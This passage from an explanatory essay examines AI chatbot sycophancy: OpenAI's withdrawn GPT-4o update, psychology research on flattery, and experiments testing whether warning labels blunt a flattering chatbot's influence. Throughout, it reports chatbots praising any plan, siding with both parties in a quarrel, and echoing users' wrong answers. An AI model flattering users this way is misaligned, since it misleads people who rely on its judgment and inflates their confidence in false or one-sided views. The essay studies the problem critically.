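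Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and launched the model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

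This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. The account is stronger evidence about the decision to launch. OpenAI gave favourable ratings more weight than the only warning it had, and now says that was wrong. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users in a trial like the model.

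## What happens when users notice the flattery

Research on people suggests that pointing out a chatbot's flattery may not be enough to lower its ratings for both warmth and competence, although there are reasons to expect it would. If the woman with the café plan realises that her chatbot would have called any plan brave, its approval should no longer make it seem capable, as with the yes-man in the worked example. Its praise should also seem less sincere, because it apparently serves some purpose other than giving her an honest opinion.

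### Flatterers among people

Psychologists use the word ingratiation for attempts to make someone like you, for example by praising them, agreeing with them or doing them favours. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined the results of earlier studies. Ingratiation slightly improved evaluations of people's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much others liked them. This looks like a halo effect in which only a little of the extra liking carries over to judgments of performance, although people eager to please the boss may also get better ratings because they do more of what the boss wants. The effects varied with the tactic and with how obvious it seemed.

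Obvious flattery can backfire. In *The slime effect*, Vonk (1998) found that people judge someone as extremely dislikeable and "slimy" when that person is likeable towards superiors and dislikeable towards subordinates. Being nice to a boss made people suspect an ulterior motive.

A chatbot rarely reveals its flattery like this, because it is pleasant to everyone and each user sees only their own conversation. The nearest equivalent would be a chatbot telling both people in a quarrel that they are right, as Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic version often did. The woman would notice only if her brother had asked the same chatbot about the café and showed her its reply.

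People may become suspicious without being prompted. In *Impressions of impression management*, Ham and Vonk (2011) had participants read about behaviour that could be either helpful or ingratiating, such as a man volunteering to help paint his boss's house. Participants then did a relearning task, which relies on people memorising a word more easily if it came to mind when they first read the description. Ham and Vonk argue that people infer ulterior motives as spontaneously as they infer other traits. If they are right, Yu and Rau's participants might have distrusted the most effusive replies even without a questionnaire about flattery.

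### The target and the onlooker

The people who judged Vonk's slimy characters were onlookers who hadn't been flattered themselves, so they lost nothing by dismissing the flatterer as insincere. The woman was the target of the compliment, and to dismiss it she would have to give up the idea that she has a gift for running cafés.

People tend to give favourable ratings to those who flatter them, and psychologists attribute this to a wish to believe good things about oneself. Similarly, in job interviews, a candidate's efforts to make a good impression raise the interviewer's ratings more than an observer's.

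The woman may favour the chatbot out of vanity, but she may also favour it because it praised a plan she already thinks is good. An onlooker who thinks the plan is reckless would hold the same praise against the chatbot.

This matters for studies in which participants only read conversations. Rehani and colleagues' readers trusted a chatbot less when they found it obsequious, but it was praising somebody else. Yu and Rau's participants were somewhere in between, because the conflicts weren't their own, but the questionnaire asked whether the AI was telling "me" what "I" wanted to hear, so they had to imagine being the target.

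Asking people to imagine receiving flattery may be enough for some purposes. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval raised performance trust at least as much when people imagined that a conflict was theirs as when they discussed a real one. But most of those approving replies were restrained in tone. People who receive praise and people who only read it should differ most when the praise is extravagant, and the evidence that ratings fall at extreme flattery comes from readers. Users who receive such praise might be slower to reduce their ratings of the AI, particularly as they usually talk to a chatbot alone, with no friend there to show skepticism.

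### Praise from a computer in 1997

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether people respond to flattery when they know it is empty. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. Each received generic feedback, praise they believed was sincere, or praise they knew was unrelated to their performance.

People who received the empty praise were in a better mood than those who got generic feedback, and they rated task performance, the interaction and the computer more highly. Their responses were similar to those of people who believed the praise was sincere.

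The similarity is less certain than the finding that empty praise was better than none. With about 14 people in each group, an experiment will usually miss differences smaller than about one standard deviation, so knowing that the praise was empty could have reduced its effect considerably without Fogg and Nass detecting it. People also knew only that the praise was uninformative, which is different from suspecting that the computer, or the company behind it, wanted something from them.

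Lee (2008) extended the experiment to a trivia game in which people knew the computer might give wrong answers, and reported results consistent with Fogg and Nass's. As in their study, the computer added compliments to its feedback. A modern chatbot can base its praise on details of someone's life and give reasons for it, which makes the praise much easier to believe.

### Warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot

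Cheng and colleagues asked their participants, who had seen no warning about sycophancy, for open-ended reflections on the AI they had used. They then had GPT-4o look for any mention of the AI being objective, unbiased or neutral. It found such mentions in 7% of the reflections on the approving AI and 8% of those on the disapproving one, a difference that could easily be chance. Few people raised the subject, so this is weak evidence of what the rest thought.

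According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), Dan Jurafsky, a Stanford computer scientist and linguist who worked on that research, said users already know that models flatter them but don't realise that sycophancy makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning people about sycophancy helps. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an approving chatbot modelled on the one in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. The chatbot was equally sycophantic for everyone, but the banner above the conversation varied. One group saw no banner, and a second read only that the chatbot was an AI and not human. A third also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth read the same warning plus a sentence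 about harm to relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on anything measured. The table shows how much ratings in the other two groups differed, as Cohen's d, from those of people who saw no banner.

| Rating | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
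| Objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the results in the first four rows are statistically significant. The warning about harms also lowered people's ratings of the replies' quality (d = −0.14). Neither warning made people feel significantly less understood, validated or cared for.

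People who read the warnings thought the chatbot was less honest, less capable and less objective, but they were about as convinced as everyone else that they had done nothing wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people perceive an AI and how it influences them, and warn that labels may give a false sense of protection.

The evidence for the gap is less clear than it looks. Performance trust fell only slightly more (0.11) than people's belief that they were right (0.08 or 0.09), though only the fall in trust was statistically significant. The researchers had also decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more. The confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right include improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so neither warning can be called ineffective on that measure. For willingness to repair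 the relationship, only the warning about harms can be called ineffective.

The gap looks more convincing when we consider the size of the original effects. Judging from the confidence intervals for Cheng and colleagues' live chats, approval raised performance trust by about 0.30 standard deviations and moral trust by about 0.27, compared with disapproval. The warnings therefore cancelled roughly a third of the gain in performance trust and about 60% of the gain in moral trust.

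Approval also raised people's belief that they were in the right by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. Even if answers had a standard deviation of 2 points, which would be large, the warnings lowered this belief by less than 0.2 points, under a fifth of the increase. The confidence intervals allow a reduction of at most 0.4 points. This is a rough comparison between two experiments, but it suggests that the warnings reduced trust in the AI more than they reduced its influence.

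### Why the advice still worked

Users can read a banner saying that a chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong and still not notice when it flatters them, because they may assume the warning is about other people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues mention research on the third-person effect, in which people accept that others are biased but doubt that they are biased themselves. This could explain why even the changes in trust were small.

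They also suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of an AI, while sycophancy works through the feeling of being understood and cared for, which the warnings left intact. They cite Chan and Sengupta (2010), who found that flattery between people can influence behaviour even when people recognise it as insincere. However, participants in the AI experiment weren't randomly assigned to feel more or less understood, so it doesn't show that this feeling convinced them they were right.

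A third suggestion is that a warning gives people a false sense of understanding how the chatbot works, which makes them more willing to rely on its advice.

A simpler explanation is also possible: an approving AI gives people reasons as well as approval. If a man left his sister off a guest list, the AI might point out that she had already cancelled on him twice. He can check this against his own memory, and it remains true however little he trusts the AI. Distrusting the AI also doesn't tell him his sister's side of the story, which the AI left out.

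Warnings can make AI less persuasive in other settings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in total, in which a general warning reduced the AI's effect on attitudes and beliefs by 45.9% (confidence interval 33% to 58%). The political topic doesn't seem to explain why the warning worked. According to Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

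It may matter whether the AI is trying to change someone's mind. People who expect an AI to push them towards a new opinion know what to resist, but resisting a sycophantic AI means arguing against an opinion they already hold. The experiments also used different warnings and measured different outcomes, so this is a guess.

People who notice flattery might move away from the flatterer's position. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* considers this as a possible explanation for why its ordinary, moderately sycophantic chatbot made people's choices less polarised. If people were reacting against the flattery, a more sycophantic chatbot should have reduced polarisation further, but that chatbot reduced it less. People may still have allowed for some flattery when deciding how seriously to take the advice, which the paper lists as one possible reason for the drop in polarisation.

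### When people want the right answer

In a small online experiment, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to be sycophantic. Participants gave a first answer to each question and then a final one. In between, they had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two.

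Of the 50 people given the standard chatbot, 47 used it and followed its reply on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 given the sycophantic version. Stated trust rose among people who had used the standard chatbot and fell by less than one point on a 5-point scale among those who had used the sycophantic one.

Half of the participants learned the correct answers as they went along, so some may simply have reacted to the chatbot's mistakes. But people who never learned the answers became distrustful too. Sixteen of them followed the sycophantic chatbot on every question, and 15 of those 16 said its replies were neither reliable nor accurate. Twelve blamed its tendency to agree with them.

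The way the experiment measured trust probably explains why people appeared to follow a chatbot they considered unreliable. People counted as following the chatbot if they consulted it and their final answer matched its reply. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever the user guessed, so anyone who consulted it, ignored its reply and kept their original guess would also count. The figure of 29 may therefore overstate how many people trusted it.

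These participants were much more critical than the programming students in Bo and colleagues' study, half of whom noticed no difference between a sycophantic chatbot and a more corrective one. Here, the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, which made it easy to spot. Many participants realised the behaviour was abnormal and attributed it to the instructions or the customised version. 38% said they would keep using language models under different conditions, such as without those instructions.

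The type of question probably mattered as well. Someone who guesses the wrong month for Napoleon's death wants to be corrected, so a chatbot that repeats the guess has failed. But someone who describes a quarrel with a sister may want sympathy as much as an opinion on who was right.

### Halo, inference or enjoyment

If people think an AI is more capable because it agrees with them, a warning about flattery should weaken that effect. The fall in performance trust and perceived objectivity fits this explanation. The fall was small, but that isn't a serious objection if many people doubted that the warning applied to them.

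People can also keep making the inference when they know a chatbot might flatter them, as the simulated users do in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. According to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, half of the simulated users became more than 99% confident of something false when the chatbot flattered them in all 100 rounds. Knowing that it might flatter them reduced the risk but did not remove it, because they couldn't always tell which replies were flattery. Real users who have read a banner have the same problem, since they know that the chatbot sometimes agrees when it shouldn't, but not whether it is doing so now.

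A halo effect should be harder to remove. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's students denied that liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and people can't correct for an influence they don't think exists. People warned that a chatbot may flatter them may not realize that flattery could also raise their opinion of its ability.

The warning experiment gives some evidence against a halo as the whole explanation. People felt just as validated and cared for with the warnings as without them, but rated the chatbot as less capable. If those feelings alone had kept the competence ratings high, the ratings should not have fallen. A general bad impression from the warnings can't easily explain the drop either, because it should also have made the chatbot seem less caring. But after reading that the chatbot agrees with users who are wrong, people may also have lowered their ratings because they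 thought the researchers expected it.

Two-thirds of the gain in performance trust remained. A halo effect could explain this, but so could people continuing to treat agreement as evidence of competence. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

People may also enjoy validation without drawing any conclusion about the flatterer's ability. Fogg and Nass's participants were in a better mood after praise they knew was empty, and Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that people who preferred a sycophantic AI liked it because they felt understood. Enjoyment explains why people still felt as validated after the warnings and were only slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again. It doesn't explain the higher competence ratings, since people can enjoy a compliment from someone they consider incompetent. It also can't fully explain why people became more convinced that they were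 right, unless feeling better about themselves was enough to persuade them.

A more specific warning would distinguish the accounts better than a banner. After the chatbot has praised the woman's plan, researchers could show her a conversation in which it told her brother, just as warmly, that the plan was reckless. She would then know that its agreement had meant nothing. If she had been inferring its competence from that agreement, her rating should drop to about what she would give a chatbot that had expressed no opinion. If her rating stayed higher, a halo effect would be the more likely reason. If she rated it low but still wanted to talk to it the next evening, that would suggest her interest had never depended on thinking it was competent.
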